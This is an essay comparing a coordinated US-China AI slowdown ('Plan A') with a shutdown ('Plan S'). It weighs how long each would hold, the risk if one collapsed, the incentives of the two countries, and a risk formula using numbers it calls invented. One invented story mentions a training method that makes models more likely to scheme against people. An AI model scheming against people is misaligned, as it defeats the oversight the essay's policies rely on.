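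Kokotajlo replies that human researchers probably can't solve the problem on their own, even in a decade. But if they had a billion aligned, human-level AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, he thinks a few years might be enough. Supporters of a shutdown answer that the hardest parts of alignment research need a kind of insight that AI isn't on track to provide.

If Kokotajlo is right, a three-to-five-year halt would achieve little by itself, and the world would need either a much longer halt or expert-level AI. Plan A would involve a large risk for little useful help if his critics are right. The evidence on AI research assistants so far is mixed, and none of it comes from AI as capable as Plan A would use.

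Some supporters of a shutdown also worry that people might survive but permanently lose control of their future. They think Plan A is better at preventing extinction than at preventing such a loss of control, and that a longer halt would give humanity more chances to notice and address the problem.

Soares still calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a good future anyone has written. Soares doubts Plan A would work as written, but thinks trying it might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S. That gives supporters of a shutdown a reason to back Plan A if it's all they can get, provided governments would act on such evidence.

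### What would a later race look like?

If Plan A collapsed, developers might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when the plan began. Kokotajlo hopes that destroying the new data centres would return the world roughly to where it was before the deal. But the two governments would have to destroy them, and they couldn't destroy the research companies had published in the meantime.

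A shutdown that lets chip factories keep running has a similar problem. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion would solve it by having governments destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them, and the specialised machines those factories need. Governments would also disperse the engineers so that the knowledge of how to rebuild the supply chain faded. The participant thinks that if the agreement failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild and train cutting-edge AI again, which would leave time to revive the agreement.

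The same participant expects a halt to cause a huge stock market crash, but guesses that announcing Plan A would cause one 30 to 50 percent as large. The hope is that the world would become more peaceful during a long halt, until China and the United States were as friendly as France and Germany are now.

A member of the project replies that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worries that by 2040 a secret team with 100,000 chips might have made its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient and be close to automating AI research, while official talks on restarting development continued. The participant answers that chips mostly wear out after about five years and that spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of finding the team. The participant adds that the team would struggle to turn a clever AI into military power in a world with few robots or advanced computers. These are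 good points, but even a 20 or 30 percent chance of missing such a project would be alarming.

An earlier, less drastic proposal, which its proposer calls "Plan A*", falls between Plans A and S. It would restrict chips heavily and let methods advance slowly, roughly the reverse of Plan A.

The participant who wants to dismantle the supply chain uses a story to argue for controlling chips instead of research. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that makes its AI subtly smarter, and India's lenient regulator approves it. The American regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worried that an ocean data centre would harm fish. By the time it raises the matter with India, European and American companies have probably copied the method. Later tests hint that the method makes models more likely to scheme against people, but the president then has to threaten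 other countries on the basis of a slightly worse test score.

The story is invented, but slow and distracted agencies are common. Its writer doubts that this kind of regulation could slow research by more than a factor of two. Inspectors can at least count chips and factories.

The AI Futures Project has a good reason for its opposite choice. If progress comes mostly from chips, governments can reverse it by destroying the chips, but they can't undo the discovery of a better algorithm. Plan A is therefore better at limiting the damage from a collapse if governments would really destroy the new data centres. If they would hesitate, having fewer chips to begin with would be safer.

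### Does the slowdown have a better exit?

Supporters of Plan A often object that a shutdown has no good way to end. A change of leaders or a geopolitical crisis could restart development suddenly, and developers might rush through the remaining stages with nearly the same risk as if they had never stopped.

Supporters of a shutdown reply that an international body could lift the restrictions step by step once researchers had produced convincing safety cases. They see no need to settle the details now, since people will know more by then. A supporter of Plan A would say this amounts to adopting Plan A later. That is largely true, but it counts against the idea that only Plan A offers a way out of the restrictions.

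Plan A describes its ending in more detail. People first build expert-level AI, then use it to work out how to align its successors. If they fail, Kokotajlo's plan lets the pause at expert level continue indefinitely. If they succeed, Astral Codex Ten says the aligned AIs could take until 2100 to build superintelligence if they needed to, because the risk of war or a broken deal would be much lower once those AIs had the final say over weapons.

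But someone still has to decide in about 2040 that the AIs deserve that authority, and a mistake might be impossible to undo. Plan A postpones that judgement until people have more evidence from advanced AI. A long shutdown would leave them with less of that evidence but possibly better theories and institutions.

Plan A also becomes harder to reverse as it succeeds. By the late 2030s, most Americans would live on payments funded by AI. A government that discovered a serious problem could still refuse to go beyond expert-level AI, but shutting down the AI it already had would be far more painful than in 2029. For the same reason, the threat to destroy data centres might become less believable. This dependence is a concern for anyone who wants to keep Plan S as a fallback.

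### Would either country want the deal?

In a debate with the AI Futures Project, a critic pointed out that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. The critic thinks this leaves the deal incomplete, because countries usually sign agreements to limit what a stronger party can get by threats. The critic also suspects that a procedure would be hard to agree on, since any tie-breaking rule that suited the United States would probably not suit China.

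Kokotajlo instead compares Plan A to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, in a passage that Rodriguez and Cox quote. Under the plan, hundreds of officials would be in constant contact and work out the details as they went, as the allies' staffs did even though the two countries had been close to enemies and still spied on each other. The alliance shows that rivals can cooperate without much trust. But it broke down soon after the war, and the allies had an obvious common enemy, whereas many officials in today's two rival countries don't yet see AI as one.

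China may also see no need for a deal. The critic estimates that the United States leads in AI by about eight months, and notes that China is ahead in many other areas, including batteries, electricity production and humanoid robots. A confident, rising country might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. A member of the project replies that the United States will have more reason to want a deal if China catches up. That is true, but both countries have to want a deal at the same time, which is probably most likely when each thinks it could lose.

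*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* reports a related objection, that China would accept equality but not permanent American superiority. Plan A largely answers this by raising the ceiling at the same rate for both countries and letting others catch up. The United States may be harder to persuade, because it would give up a lead that Trump says he wants to keep.

The two countries' leaders may also not want what their citizens want. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion says Plan A would make ordinary Chinese people much richer but might weaken Xi Jinping and his inner circle, who would make the decision. A member of the project answers that those leaders could lose everything if the United States reached superintelligence first. This reply works only if the Chinese leaders believe that superintelligence is near and that they are losing the race to build it.

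Citizens might object to the surveillance. The critic says that under Plan A, only 100,000 chips worldwide would carry a full guarantee that companies kept no record of people's conversations with AI. Another 100 million would have a weaker guarantee, and up to 100 billion would have none. So the full guarantee would cover about one chip in a million, at a time when nearly all business and politics would run on AI. A member of the project says the plan would still work with far more private computing. They also think that of the five plans, only the shutdown could plausibly be called less frightening in this respect, though it would need closer surveillance of researchers.

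Many of these objections are weaker against a shutdown, because neither economy would come to depend on data centres that its rival could destroy. But a shutdown also offers the signatories less, since nobody gets new AI or the growth it brings. Both plans require governments to track the world's AI chips. Some supporters of a shutdown argue that any government willing to do this would already be so worried about AI that stopping would be a fairly small further step.

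Plan S might be more popular than Plan A, because it would appeal to people who dislike AI, while Plan A would automate most of their jobs. Axios notes that any such plan would face a gridlocked Congress and tension with China. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which could be the first step towards either plan.

### An example with invented numbers

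The earlier formula for the value of pursuing a policy also works for risk. Let *a* be the chance that governments adopt a policy, *h* the chance that it holds, *p* the risk of catastrophe if it holds, *c* the risk if it collapses, and *R* the risk in a race. The overall risk is

*a* × [*h* × *p* + (1 − *h*) × *c*] + (1 − *a*) × *R*

Suppose that *c* is 25 percent and *R* is 30 percent. All the numbers here are invented.

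| Policy | Chance of adoption | Chance of holding | Risk if it holds | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 20% | 50% | 5% | 27.0% |
| Halt | 10% | 40% | 2% | 28.6% |
| More durable halt | 10% | 70% | 2% | 27.9% |
| More durable halt, easier to adopt | 15% | 70% | 2% | 26.8% |

The slowdown beats the first halt mostly because governments are twice as likely to adopt it. If they were certain to adopt whichever policy people campaigned for, the risk would be 15 percent with the slowdown and 15.8 percent with the halt. In that case, the halt would be safer if its chance of holding rose from 40 percent to about 44 percent. When adoption is uncertain, a halt with a 70 percent chance of holding beats the slowdown if the halt's chance of adoption is above about 14 percent.

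The risk after a collapse could also differ between the policies. Lifland expects a failed slowdown to leave behind more alignment research. If that lowered *c* to 20 percent for the slowdown alone, the slowdown's overall risk would be 26.5 percent. But if a halt included dismantling the chip supply chain, a new race would start much more slowly. If this cut *c* to 15 percent for the halt, the halt would beat the original slowdown once its chance of adoption was above about 15 percent, even with a 40 percent chance of holding.

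The formula treats adoption and durability as separate, although a disaster frightening enough to make governments adopt a halt might also make them keep it. It treats a halt that collapses in its second year the same as one that collapses in its twelfth. It leaves out the people who would die waiting for cures, and it includes the danger of war or tyranny only where these cause the catastrophe itself. It counts extinction and a permanent loss of human control as the same outcome, which some supporters of a shutdown would reject.

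Vitalik Buterin, quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, thinks many critics of the plan have a more basic disagreement with it about whether superintelligence is coming soon. Someone who put *R* at 1 percent would see little reason to adopt either policy. Buterin suggests that the two camps agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make everyone more open to a slowdown or pause. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that people would honour such an agreement, since the world has already passed several supposed red lines without stopping.

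The formula also assumes that people choose one policy and keep it. Governments could halt for a few years and then move to a slowdown, as Lifland's version of Plan S does, or start with Plan A and stop if the warnings became serious enough, as Soares hopes. A campaign for either policy could help the other by getting governments to start tracking chips, or hurt it by dividing the people who want to end the race.
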